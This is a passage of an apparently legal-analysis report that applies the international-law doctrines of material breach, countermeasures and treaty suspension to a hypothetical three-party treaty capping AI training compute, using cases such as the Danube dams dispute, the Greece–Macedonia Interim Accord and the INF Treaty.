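# Material breach and countermeasures in international law as models for releasing parties from AI safety obligations

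## Treaties, breaches and the ways out of an obligation

Material breach and countermeasures are doctrines of international law about how States may respond when another State breaks an obligation to them. Courts and lawyers developed them through disputes about rivers, air routes and embassies. They also bear on whether parties to an agreement to restrain artificial intelligence may stop complying if another party breaks it, a question any such agreement is likely to raise.

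Many people would say that one party's obligation lapses, wholly or for a time, because another party has broken its own. This report calls that reciprocal release. Someone who has paid for a delivery that never arrives does not expect to pay the next instalment, and a government that held back its AI developers while a rival cheated will feel much the same. International law accepts reciprocal release but limits it, because governments often accuse each other of breaches, some of the accusations are wrong, and a treaty that ended at the first accusation would not bind anyone for long.

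### What a treaty is, and why a breach does not end it

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, whose text appears in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980), sets out the main rules on treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between States governed by international law, whatever its title, so a "convention", a "protocol" or an exchange of letters can be one. A company's published safety promise is not a treaty because it is not an agreement between States.

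The Convention covers only written agreements, which leaves out some apparent agreements on AI. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Article 3 leaves open whether a spoken understanding may bind States under other rules. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how the understanding would operate or who would monitor it. Without those details, it would be hard to say what would count as breaking it.

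States usually accept a treaty in two stages. A representative signs, and the State later ratifies, formally confirming its consent, often after a vote in parliament. Between signature and ratification, Article 18 obliges the State only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Once the treaty is in force for the State, it becomes a party, and Article 26, headed *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), requires it to perform the treaty in good faith. A change of government or a new domestic statute is no excuse, since Article 27 bars a party from relying on its own law to justify a failure to perform.

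A breach by one party does not by itself end a treaty. Under Article 42, a treaty ends or stops operating only through its own provisions or on a ground that the Convention recognises. Breach is one of those grounds, but under Article 60 a serious enough breach only "entitles" the other party to invoke it as a ground for ending or suspending the treaty. If the other party does nothing, both sides remain bound. If it acts for long enough as though it accepted that the treaty was still in force, it loses the right under Article 45. A party that does want to act must first notify the others, under Article 65, of what it proposes to do and why.

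A State that breaks a treaty does not free itself from its obligations by doing so. This follows from a second set of rules, the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted to cover what a State owes after it violates any international obligation. The rules call the State that commits the violation the responsible State, and the State whose rights it violates the injured State. Under Article 29 the responsible State must still perform the obligation it broke. It must also stop the violation if it is continuing, and make full reparation for the injury.

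### The ways out, and the response that needs none

A party can be released from its treaty obligations by termination or suspension. Under Article 70 of the Convention, termination permanently ends the parties' duty to perform, but rights and debts that arose from earlier performance survive. Suspension leaves the treaty in existence. Under Article 72, the States concerned need not perform towards each other during the suspension, but they must not do anything that would tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption. That restriction could matter a good deal for AI. For example, a State might suspend a ban on publishing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and then post the weights of its best model online. It could not get them back afterwards, and the other parties would have a fair argument that it had obstructed resumption.

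A State that wants to stop performing has several routes, and they differ in what opens them and how long they last.

| Route | Trigger | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal clause | Whatever the clause requires, typically a period of notice; nobody need have broken anything | The State leaves, normally from the whole treaty at once | For good |
| Article 60, material breach | Another party unlawfully repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose | Termination, or suspension of all or part of the treaty | For good after termination; otherwise while the suspension lasts |
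| Countermeasure | Another State has violated any international obligation owed to the injured State and has not put it right | The obligation stands, but the law excuses the injured State for not performing it towards the responsible State | Temporary; the excuse ends when the responsible State complies |
| Article 62, fundamental change of circumstances | An unforeseen change removes an essential basis of consent and radically transforms what remains to be performed | Termination, withdrawal or suspension | For good, or while a suspension lasts |
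| Retorsion | Any reason at all | No release, because the act breaks no obligation | As long as the State likes |

Withdrawal is the simplest route where the treaty provides for it. Where it does not, Article 56 allows a party to withdraw only if the parties meant to permit this or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the party must give at least twelve months' notice. Unless the treaty allows otherwise, Article 44 lets a party withdraw only from the treaty as a whole, so it cannot drop one burdensome clause and keep the benefit of the rest. Article 60, however, permits partial suspension.

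Suspension under Article 60 and a countermeasure can look identical from outside, because in both cases a State stops doing what it promised after another State broke a promise first. The Commission's commentary, *Countermeasures*, distinguishes them by their effect on the obligation. Suspension under Article 60 changes the legal obligation itself, so the State has nothing to perform for the time being. A countermeasure leaves the obligation in place. The injured State breaks it, but is excused if its breach is a necessary and proportionate response to the earlier wrong and aims to bring the responsible State back into compliance, not to punish it. If the injured State was mistaken about the earlier wrong, it has no excuse and has itself broken the law, so a State taking countermeasures acts, in the commentary's words, "at its peril".

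Countermeasures are easier to use in one respect, because they don't require a material breach as Article 60 does. Even a fairly small violation can justify one if it injures a State and the response is proportionate.

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that violates no obligation, so a state needs no release to do it. The commentary's examples are limits on diplomatic contact, embargoes of various kinds and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. In AI, as VOA notes, the United States restricts China's access to high-end chips while licensing some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. To the extent that no trade agreement forbids this restriction, it is retorsion and needs no legal justification. If the two countries had signed a treaty promising each other access to chips, the same restriction would be a breach and would need one. The more the parties promise in a treaty, the fewer responses they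 can make without a legal justification when one of them cheats.

### Who made the rules, and what force they have

The International Law Commission drafted both sets of rules, but what happened to the two drafts afterwards was very different. States negotiated the draft on treaties at a conference in Vienna in 1968 and 1969 and adopted it as a convention, which needed thirty-five ratifications or accessions to take effect. A State accedes when it joins without having signed first. Reaching thirty-five took about ten years. According to the list in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office edition, Togo supplied the thirty-fifth on 28 December 1979, and the Convention entered into force on 27 January 1980.

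As a treaty, the Convention binds only its parties, and under Article 4 it applies only to treaties they conclude after it has entered into force for them. This matters for AI because the United States signed in April 1970 but has never ratified, and it is hard to imagine a serious treaty on advanced AI without US participation. Non-parties are still bound by custom, the rules that bind States because States generally follow them in the belief that the law requires it. The Convention leaves such rules untouched, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has treated Article 60 as largely a statement of existing custom. The United States would therefore face much the same rules on breach, though it could argue about details. It would not be bound by the Convention's procedures for settling disputes, though the AI treaty could contain its own.

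The Commission adopted the 2001 Articles on 3 August 2001, but they never became a treaty, so no State has signed or ratified them. Their authority depends on how far governments and courts accept them as an accurate account of customary law. *Countermeasures* collects good but uneven evidence of that acceptance. In a 1997 judgment on a Danube dam project, the International Court of Justice relied partly on the Commission's draft in setting out the conditions for a lawful countermeasure. That is a strong endorsement, although the Commission later amended the draft. In a trade dispute over Mexican taxes on soft drinks, the European Communities called the finished Articles a codification of customary law, but they were arguing against Mexico's position, so the statement shows only what one important participant was willing to assert. The trade panel in the same case used the text of the Articles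 in 2005 only to help it interpret a phrase in a trade agreement.

Both sets of rules are defaults. Any provision on breach in the treaty itself takes precedence over Article 60, and the commentary describes the rules on countermeasures as "residual", meaning that States may exclude or modify them by a special rule. Negotiators of an AI treaty could therefore agree on quite different responses to cheating, and the default rules would apply if they did not.

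### An example treaty on AI

At the start of December 2026 no binding treaty limits frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), so the two doctrines can serve only as models for agreements that governments might yet make. The nearest existing text, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, and by September only the European Union had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety the same month (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). The US–China arrangement of September provides for exchanging views and for a channel to communicate about incidents, but it doesn't limit anyone's models, judging by the passages from both governments quoted in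 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was still asking States to "begin discussions" on a common framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons, but a Geneva conference gave itself two more years, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). The UN General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on AI for 15 December, which Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes as a way of building support for a further dialogue in May 2027.

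The doctrines are easier to follow with a definite text to apply them to. The following treaty is an invention, and no government has proposed it. States A, B and C are its only parties, and they agree that:

1. no party will carry out or allow a training run that uses more than 10^26 operations;
2. each party will open its data centres to inspection by the others;
3. the parties will keep a hotline and give notice of serious incidents within 24 hours;
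4. no party will deploy, or allow anyone to deploy, a model that could seriously help someone make mass-casualty weapons, unless it has tested safeguards;
5. no party will publish, or allow anyone to publish, the weights of the strongest models;
6. the parties will submit disputes to arbitration, in which a panel that they appoint gives a binding decision;
7. the parties will allow the sale of advanced chips to one another.

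Most of this has a counterpart in proposals that researchers and campaigners have made since 2023. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed them in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that most would regulate AI by the amount of computation used in training, the process that sets a model's weights. Computation is usually measured in arithmetic operations. More of it tends to produce a more capable model, and it is comparatively easy to detect and count. The proposed thresholds run from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, so the example's cap is loose by comparison. It matches the level at which a US executive order under President Biden required developers to report their training runs. Scholefield and colleagues also found proposals for audits, security rules against the theft of weights, and restrictions on trade with States that do not meet agreed standards. The treaty they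 recommend would put large runs under strict oversight, with a power to pause development. The example simply forbids such runs, which makes the legal questions easier to isolate.

It also makes some breaches much easier to identify than others. Whether a run exceeded 10^26 operations is a factual question, although answering it may take inspectors. Honest experts can differ on whether a model could "seriously help" a weapon-maker and whether its protections count as safeguards. The review reports that tests of dangerous capabilities are still an immature science, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has said such tests cannot certify a system as safe. An accusation under clause 4 would therefore tend to be easier to dispute than one under clause 1. The cap, however, becomes less effective as better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation. One proposal in the review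 would have the parties meet at least yearly to revise their threshold, while two other researchers suggest revisions every couple of months. The example treaty leaves the number fixed.

In the main scenario, B secretly trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the cap, and A and C find out. With only two parties the law would be fairly simple, because Article 60 lets the victim of a material breach terminate a two-party treaty. C complicates this because it has kept its own promises and relied on A's as well as B's, and anything A does in response to B may also harm C.

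A cannot count on withdrawing, because the treaty has no withdrawal clause. Even if the treaty's nature implied a right to withdraw, A would have to wait a year and give up all seven clauses. A can immediately cancel any help it gives B voluntarily. Clause 7 makes chip sales an obligation, however, so A would need Article 60 or the rules on countermeasures to justify an embargo against B.

A may also want to treat the clauses differently. It may want to train a model as large as B's or turn B's inspectors away. Someone in its government may propose cutting the hotline, or releasing a model without the safeguards that clause 4 requires, arguing that B no longer deserves A's restraint. B's secret run gives A an understandable reason to want out of the cap, but it has a much less clear connection to warning C about an accident or keeping models that help weapon-makers off the market.

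## What counts as a material breach

Before A can rely on Article 60, it must show that B's secret run was a material breach. For the founders of international law, any breach was enough. Hugo Grotius, a Dutch jurist, wrote in 1625 that one party's violation released the other because "every clause has the binding force of a condition". Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist, wrote in 1758 that the injured State could force the offender to perform or declare the treaty dissolved. Bruno Simma quotes both passages in *Separate Opinion of Judge Simma* and notes that similar statements were common until the 1960s. Under Grotius's rule, if B sent an incident notice an hour late, A and C would be free to train models of any size.

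### How lawyers narrowed the rule

By the nineteenth century some writers wanted to limit release to important breaches. W. E. Hall pointed out that a party can slightly infringe many treaties without touching anything essential, and that releasing the others every time would reward States that took their promises lightly. But he also recognized that each promise in a treaty may have been made partly in exchange for another, and that one party has no business deciding what is essential to the other. Under his test, breaking a stipulation material to the treaty's main object would free the other party, while breaking an unconnected one seldom would. He did not expect this to restrain a dishonest government, but he thought a "candid mind" could apply it.

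The few international cases were of little help in defining a material breach. In a 1925 arbitration, Peru argued that Chile had prevented a promised plebiscite in the disputed territory of Tacna and Arica, and so had released Peru from the clause providing for it. The arbitrator, US President Calvin Coolidge, answered that only abuses serious enough to frustrate the agreement's purpose could release Peru, and that Peru had not shown any. In 1937 Belgium claimed that the Netherlands had lost the right to invoke an 1863 treaty on the waters of the Meuse by breaking it. The Permanent Court of International Justice found no Dutch breach and did not decide whether one would have had that effect, though Judge Anzilotti, dissenting, called the principle behind Belgium's argument "so just, so equitable, so universally recognized" that it had to apply between States.

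The International Law Commission asked one of its members, the British lawyer Sir Humphrey Waldock, to draft a rule. Waldock (1963), in *Second report on the law of treaties*, had two conflicting concerns. He wrote that "good sense and equity rebel" at holding a State to a bargain that the other side refuses to keep. But a State may also allege a trivial or invented breach as a pretext for leaving a treaty that has become inconvenient. He found that in most of the recorded cases, the State that ended the treaty had already decided to do so for other reasons and was unwilling to discuss the law seriously.

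Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, Waldock's predecessor, had worried mainly that States would use breaches as pretexts for leaving treaties. His draft required a "fundamental" breach, one that went to the root of the relationship and amounted to a denial of the treaty obligation. Waldock thought this test rather strict. He preferred "material" because "fundamental" might suggest that only provisions on the treaty's central purpose counted. An ancillary provision can still be the reason a State agreed to join. His example was a clause requiring arbitration of disputes, which is unrelated to a treaty's main aims, but without which some governments would never have signed.

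Waldock's own test had two parts. First, the parties must evidently have regarded the provision as a condition of entering the treaty. He proposed to judge this by whether they had allowed reservations to it (statements a State makes on joining to exclude or alter a provision's effect for itself) or, if the treaty did not mention reservations, by the treaty's object and purpose. Second, the breach had to be so substantial that it was "tantamount to setting aside" the provision. Refusing an arbitration that the treaty required would automatically count as a material breach.

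His colleagues were sceptical, as the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 692nd meeting* (1963) shows. Herbert Briggs, the American member, said that almost any breach would pass the object-and-purpose test. He wanted the injured State to have only a right to suspend the treaty until a court had decided the matter. Alfred Verdross of Austria saw no objective way to sort material breaches from the rest, and asked how anyone could pick out the material articles of a treaty on consular relations. Shabtai Rosenne of Israel went further, arguing that because States cannot make reservations to a treaty between two parties, each must regard every provision as important, so any breach would be material. For two-party treaties, his view comes close to Grotius's rule.

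By 1966 the International Law Commission had dropped the test based on reservations, the separate item on arbitration and the requirement that the breach be substantial. Draft Article 57 in its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966) defined a material breach in the two forms now in Article 60(3). The Commission kept the word "material" for Waldock's reason and repeated his point about ancillary provisions.

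### Article 60 phrase by phrase

Under Article 60(1), a material breach of a bilateral treaty entitles only the other party to "invoke the breach as a ground" for ending or suspending the treaty. The International Law Commission chose those words to make clear that the injured State cannot simply declare the treaty terminated. If the accused State denies the breach, or denies that it was material, the two must seek a peaceful solution.

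The injured State may respond by "terminating the treaty or suspending its operation in whole or in part". Waldock would have let it cancel only the provision that the other side had broken. Grigory Tunkin, the Soviet member, objected that removing provisions from a treaty could change its character completely. In the final wording, "in whole or in part" most naturally applies only to suspension. On that reading, if the example treaty had just two parties, A could suspend the training cap and keep the rest in force, but could not terminate the cap while holding B to everything else.

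The first form of material breach under Article 60(3) is "a repudiation of the treaty not sanctioned by the present Convention", in which a State declares itself no longer bound without a lawful ground. A State that gives notice under a withdrawal clause does not repudiate the treaty. Waldock agreed with Vattel that treaties would be empty formalities if a State could free itself by repudiating them.

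The second form is far more likely to cause argument. A State commits it by breaking a clause that is "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". The word "essential" describes the clause, so the definition depends on how important the clause is, not on how badly the State broke it. The word "accomplishment" makes the test partly a practical one of whether the treaty could achieve its aim without the clause. An inspection clause can therefore qualify, even though inspection is not itself the treaty's aim. The Commission wrote of "any object or purpose" in its commentary, so a treaty with several aims may have essential provisions for each.

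The wording leaves open whether a trivial violation of an essential provision is enough, though on the text alone it seems to be. Waldock had required a substantial breach, and the Commission removed that requirement, so it is awkward to read it back in. Yet the commentary on the same paragraph records that the members were unanimous that the breach must be "of a serious character". Perhaps they thought that violating an essential provision was always serious, but a State can violate one in a trivial way, for example by filing an important report a day late.

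The Convention's rules of interpretation favour the literal reading, because they put the text first and give the drafting history only a supporting role. But that reading again allows the pretexts that Waldock feared. The harm is somewhat limited because the injured State may choose to suspend only part of the treaty and must follow a procedure before acting. A government that wants to stay within the law would still be wise to assume that a tribunal will expect a breach of some seriousness.

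### Withholding performance without Article 60

Article 60 does not let a State terminate or suspend a treaty because its partner breached an inessential provision. In a case decided in 2011, Greece argued that an older rule, the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus* ("exception of a non-performed contract"), covers such breaches. The rule comes from Roman contract law, where someone accused of not performing a contract could answer that the accuser had not performed either.

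The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 December 2011* (2011) describes a dispute over a country's name. In an Interim Accord of 1995, Greece agreed not to object if its northern neighbour applied to join international organisations, unless the organisation was going to call it something other than "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia", the name then used in the United Nations. When NATO considered the country's candidacy at Bucharest in April 2008, Greece objected anyway, because the two governments had still not agreed on a permanent name. The Court held by fifteen votes to one that Greece had broken the Accord.

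Greece argued in the alternative that, even if it had broken its promise, its neighbour had broken the Accord first. It said this excused Greece on three grounds: the *exceptio*, Article 60 and countermeasures. The *exceptio* was the most convenient because, according to Greece, it did not require a material breach and a State could use it without first notifying anyone or proving anything. The broken obligation only had to be the counterpart of the one that the State was withholding. Greece's neighbour replied that Article 60 was a complete set of rules on responses to material breach, and that Greece's promise was not the counterpart of the duties that Greece accused it of breaking.

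In *Application of Interim Accord* (2011), Greece alleged breaches of six provisions, on matters that included history textbooks, billboards in Skopje and the renaming of an airport. The International Court of Justice found only one breach. In 2004 an army regiment had used a symbol that the Accord prohibited, and the use stopped the same year after Greece complained. The Court held that this was not a material breach and found no evidence that Greece's objection in 2008 was a response to it. Since Greece had not met the conditions it had itself proposed for the *exceptio*, the Court declined to decide whether international law contains such a rule.

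The finding on the symbol is relevant to the dispute about trivial violations but doesn't resolve it, because the judges gave no reasons. They may have thought that the ban on the symbol was not essential to the Accord, or that one regiment's use of it was too minor a violation. Their statement that "this incident" could not be a material breach slightly supports the second explanation.

The lack of a link between breach and response may matter more in practice. Simma was convinced that nobody in Athens had thought of the 2008 objection as a response to a breach, and that Greece's lawyers came up with the argument afterwards. A would have the same problem if it had already planned a run above the cap for commercial reasons and cited B's run only when C complained.

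Simma agreed with the outcome but thought the Court should have said outright that the *exceptio* no longer exists. He accepted the idea behind it, because the fear that others will respond in kind gives States a strong reason to keep their word, and most legal systems recognise some version of the principle in contract law. But domestic courts can check whether the other side really failed to perform, while States often have no court available and each government judges its own case. Article 60 limited the principle by requiring a material breach and a procedure. Since Article 42 closes the list of grounds for suspending a treaty, he saw no room for an additional, unwritten right.

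In 1970, however, he had wanted to keep a modest *exceptio* for minor breaches. Forty years later he doubted that it made sense to free responses to minor breaches from the conditions that apply to grave ones. On his later view, a State injured by a minor breach can still take proportionate countermeasures, because the Convention does not affect the rules on State responsibility.

Another judge in the case thought that the *exceptio* partly survives. *Declaration of Judge Bennouna* (Bennouna, 2011) would have confined it to pairs of obligations where performing one is inconceivable without the other. He found only one such pair in the Interim Accord, the neighbour's agreement to enter NATO under its provisional name and Greece's promise not to object. The Commission's last statement on the subject can be read to support either judge. In 1999 James Crawford, who was preparing its articles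 on State responsibility, proposed one that would excuse a State if another's earlier breach of the same or a related obligation had directly prevented it from performing. The Commission dropped the proposal and remarked that the *exceptio* was best seen as a feature of certain mutual obligations. Simma took this to mean that the Commission had abandoned the *exceptio*. It could equally mean that some promises are conditional by nature, so a State that withholds performance when the condition fails breaches nothing and needs no release.

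If a treaty's text makes one duty depend on another, the two judges would probably reach the same result, because the treaty's own provisions on breach take priority over Article 60. They disagree when the text does not settle the matter. Even under Bennouna's version, A could not automatically close its data centres if B turned A's inspectors away. He relied on a 2008 case in which Djibouti could not invoke reciprocity against France under a treaty on legal assistance in criminal matters, because France's duty to help did not depend on Djibouti's having helped. Clause 2 of the example treaty similarly requires each party to open its data centres without making A's duty conditional on B's.

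Simma's strongest textual argument rests on Article 42, which binds only parties to the Convention, and the United States is not one. To hold the United States to the same conclusion, the other side would have to show that custom also excludes the *exceptio*. That would be difficult because past practice consists largely of self-serving accusations and denials.

### Three disputes over material breach

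The evidence that Article 60 itself reflects custom is better. In 1966 the UN General Assembly declared an end to the mandate under which South Africa governed South West Africa, now Namibia, because South Africa had broken its terms. In a 1971 advisory opinion that Simma discusses, the Court treated the mandate as a treaty and accepted that the Assembly's action was justified. It said that Article 60 could "in many respects" be considered a codification of existing custom. The Convention did not enter into force until 1980, so the Court could apply the rule only as custom. But the qualifier "in many respects" leaves a State outside the Convention free to dispute a particular detail.

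Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in a 1977 treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, and Czechoslovakia began to build a substitute on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary announced that it was terminating the treaty, partly because of those works. In 1997 the Court held that only a material breach of the treaty itself could justify termination, while other violations might justify countermeasures. It found that Hungary's termination was premature because Czechoslovakia did not breach the treaty until it diverted the river that October.

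A could easily make the same mistake. Suppose that satellite images show B building a data centre large enough for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations. Clause 1 prohibits the run but does not mention building the data centre. If A ended the treaty because of the images, its termination would be premature, as Hungary's was, even if B later carried out the run.

The closest precedent for an arms-control treaty on AI is the US dispute with Russia over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. On 4 December 2018 the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, declared that Russia was in material breach because of its 9M729 missile, and that the United States would suspend its own obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to compliance. On 1 February 2019 he announced that the suspension would start the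 next day and gave six months' notice of withdrawal under Article XV, the treaty's withdrawal clause. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019. Russia denied that the missile could fly as far as 500 kilometres, accused the United States of breaches of its own, and suspended the treaty as well.

Nobody disputed that the ban on missiles was essential to a treaty that did little else, so the argument was about the facts, which no court ever examined. The United States invoked material breach only to suspend the treaty and left under the withdrawal clause, so it did not have to win that argument to leave. A has no such clause. The episode is also modest evidence that the rule binds States outside the Convention, since the United States used the Convention's term although it has never ratified the Convention.

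### Four breaches of the example treaty

The definition in Article 60(3) applies however many parties a treaty has, so it covers A, B and C, although A and C have a more complicated choice of responses than they would in a two-party treaty. The example treaty doesn't state its object and purpose, but its clauses suggest that the parties want to stop one another from building or releasing dangerously capable AI. The training cap, the rule on safeguards and the ban on publishing weights serve that aim directly.

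Suppose a company in B finishes a run at 1.02 × 10^26 operations, 2 per cent over the cap. B has violated clause 1 by allowing the run, and because clause 1 is as essential as any provision in the treaty, this is a material breach on the literal reading. A tribunal that looked for seriousness would probably disagree. Two per cent more computation adds very little to a model's capability, and the company may have miscounted or stopped a few hours late. A single overrun that B admits and corrects looks much like the regiment's symbol. The answer would be different if B's companies overran by 2 per cent every time and B defended them, because B would then be replacing the agreed cap with a higher one. The negotiators could prevent the argument by writing a margin of error into clause 1, or by providing that any overrun is material.

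B's secret run at five times the cap is material under every version of the test, including Fitzmaurice's, which depended partly on whether the breach left any reason to trust the offender's future performance. It falls under the second form of material breach rather than repudiation, because B never denied that the treaty bound it and presumably hid the run because it knew that it did. B's best defence might be Hall's observation that an important provision can become unimportant as circumstances change. B could argue that better algorithms have made a cap fixed years ago irrelevant. That is a reason to revise the cap, but it does little for B's defence, since the same algorithms would also make a run at five times the cap more powerful, and no other clause limits training.

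If B refuses to let inspectors into a data centre, it breaks a clause that is ancillary in the way Waldock described. Inspection does not itself make any model safer, but without it A and C may not be able to tell whether B is respecting the cap, and they might well have refused to sign a treaty that lacked it. Clause 2 is therefore probably essential, and a flat refusal would be a material breach even if the building held only web servers. A one-day delay while B repairs a cooling system probably would not be. The difficult cases fall in between, for example when B admits the inspectors but keeps them out of one hall on grounds of military secrecy. A and C would then need to know how much computing equipment the hall could hold.

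Finally, B reports a serious incident three days after it happened instead of within 24 hours. The violation is easy to prove, but whether clause 3 is essential is debatable. If warning one another of accidents is a separate aim of the treaty, the notice clause is plainly essential to it. On the literal reading, A would then have a ground for suspending the cap on training because B sent a message late, which is a good argument against that reading. A tribunal would more likely consider the effect of the delay. If the incident was a minor fault, the delay had no effect. If thieves had copied the weights of a dangerous model and A lost two days in which it could have protected its hospitals, the delay defeated the purpose of the clause, and A would have a much stronger claim that the breach was material. In the ordinary case, A can protest, ask for an explanation and claim reparation for any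 harm. It could also take a small and temporary countermeasure, but Article 60 would not release it from the cap.

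## When one party's breach releases every party

Even if A can show that B's secret run was a material breach, A still has to deal with C, which has kept its promises. For treaties with more than two parties, Article 60(2) gives different powers to all the innocent parties acting together, to a party especially affected by the breach and, in some treaties, to any innocent party acting alone.

### Who may respond, and against whom

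If A and C agree, they may suspend or terminate the treaty without B's consent, either in their relations with B or among all three. They could remove B from the treaty and keep the cap between themselves, or abandon the cap altogether. Article 60(2) allows termination only by such an agreement, which must be unanimous among the parties other than the violator. A needs only C's consent in the example treaty, but the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has about 190 parties, and a single ally of the violator could block a joint response there.

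A party "specially affected" by the breach needs nobody's consent, but it may only suspend the treaty, and only between itself and the violator. If B stops selling chips to A, in breach of clause 7, but keeps selling them to C, A may stop selling chips to B, while trade between A and C continues. The International Law Commission thought A's position was much like that of the victim in a two-party treaty. It did not give such a party the power to terminate because the other parties also have an interest in the treaty, especially one that lays down general rules for many States. It also considered whether even suspension went too far for treaties of that kind, but decided that it would be inequitable to let a violator go on enforcing a treaty against its victim.

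This power does not help A with the training cap. A can sell chips to C and refuse them to B, but it cannot suspend the cap towards B alone, because training a model above the cap would also break its obligation to C. The Commission noticed the same problem in disarmament treaties. A State that rearms in response to a violation also breaks its promise to every party that has complied, but if it does not rearm, it may have no protection against the violator's weapons.

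The Commission solved this by letting any innocent party suspend the treaty "with respect to itself", towards all the others and without their consent. A party can do so only if the treaty is of such a character that one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party" with respect to further performance. Under the 1966 draft, an innocent party could simply suspend. The adopted Convention instead lets it "invoke the breach as a ground" for suspending the treaty, so A has to notify the others first. The Convention also allows suspension "in whole or in part", so A may suspend only clause 1.

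A cannot terminate the cap in this way, but the practical result may be similar. Once A suspends the cap, C no longer owes A any restraint, because suspension frees both sides. C still owes the cap to B, but can suspend that too. If it does, the treaty would remain in force with no party observing its main clause.

### Reciprocal, interdependent and integral obligations

The special rule for disarmament treaties came from a classification Fitzmaurice developed in the late 1950s. He divided treaty obligations by how far one party's duty depends on performance by the others.

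States exchange reciprocal obligations pair by pair. The usual example is the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, under which Japan protects the French embassy in Tokyo and France protects the Japanese embassy in Paris. A dispute between the two over this protection does not change Brazil's rights and duties.

An obligation is interdependent when each party performs it only because all the others do. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and their guns, and a power that exceeded those limits would have weakened the naval position of every other party.

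Integral obligations bind each party regardless of what the others do. Under the Genocide Convention of 1948, a State does not gain the right to commit genocide because its neighbour has done so. Fitzmaurice's *Fourth report on the Law of Treaties* (1959) describes the force of such an obligation as "self-existent, absolute and inherent for each party".

In that report Fitzmaurice proposed that one party's failure to perform should excuse an "equivalent and corresponding" failure by the others for as long as it lasted. He excluded integral treaties, and in treaties with several parties he allowed the response only towards the party at fault. He thought the rule worked best for simple withholding. If A denies B a tariff concession, B can deny A the same one, but if A fails to pay a debt, B may have no matching payment to hold back. But he applied the rule to interdependent obligations as well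 as reciprocal ones, and a party cannot exceed a cap on arms or training towards the violator alone. In his 1957 report he had instead proposed letting the other parties end an interdependent treaty completely after a fundamental breach. The Commission's eventual rule lies between the two, since it lets a party suspend its obligations towards everyone but not end them.

The Convention uses none of Fitzmaurice's labels. Article 60(2)(c) roughly covers his interdependent treaties, and Article 60(5) protects those of his integral duties that safeguard people in humanitarian treaties. His ideas also influenced Articles 41 and 58, which restrict side deals between some parties. Under these articles, A and C could not lawfully agree to exempt each other from the cap while B was keeping it, because B relies on the restraint of both.

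Article 42(b)(ii) of the 2001 Articles is the equivalent rule, and it defines which States are injured when the broken obligation was owed to a group. Every other member of the group is injured if the breach radically changes the position of all of them with respect to further performance. The wording is close to Article 60(2)(c) of the Convention, except that the breach, rather than the treaty, must be "of such a character".

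The difference matters for the company in B that overran the cap by 2 per cent. If the cap is interdependent and any violation of an essential clause is material, A could suspend clause 1 because of that overrun. But A would not be an injured State under Article 42(b)(ii), because a 2 per cent overrun does not radically change any party's position, so it could not take countermeasures on that ground. It would be odd if A could not take a small temporary countermeasure but could suspend the treaty's central promise. This is another reason to expect a tribunal to require a serious breach under Article 60.

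Most treaties, including the example, mix different kinds of obligations. Clause 7, on chip sales, operates between pairs of parties, so A can suspend it towards B without affecting C. Clause 1 is the best candidate for an interdependent obligation, but Article 60(2)(c) refers to the character of the treaty as a whole. A would be wise to rely on the article for clause 1 only, since B's secret run does not change A's position on, say, the hotline.

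### Whether the training cap is interdependent

The argument for treating clause 1 like a limit on warships has three premises:

1. Each party accepts the cap only because the others do.
2. One secret run removes what the others gained by their restraint.
3. Suspending the cap restores the others' position.

The first premise is plausible. A State that wanted to limit its own developers for its own safety could do so by statute, without inspectors or arbitrators. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, provides some further evidence, describing developers who wish, or claim to wish, to slow down and spend more on safety but cannot because competitors would overtake them. A government would feel the same pressure more strongly if it thought its security was at stake. Clause 1 doesn't say that each party's duty depends on the others' compliance, but neither do most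 disarmament treaties.

The other two premises depend on what the parties are afraid of. The numbers below are invented, and only the way they change matters.

Suppose first that the parties fear one another. While all three observe the cap, A estimates a 1 per cent chance that a rival will use superior AI to coerce or defeat it. B then trains a model with five times the computation that A may use, which raises the chance to 6 per cent. If A suspends the cap and trains a model as large as B's, the two are level again and the chance falls back to 1 per cent. Both premises hold here. Margins in this field are narrow enough for one hidden run to matter. Finke estimates that the best American models are only about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

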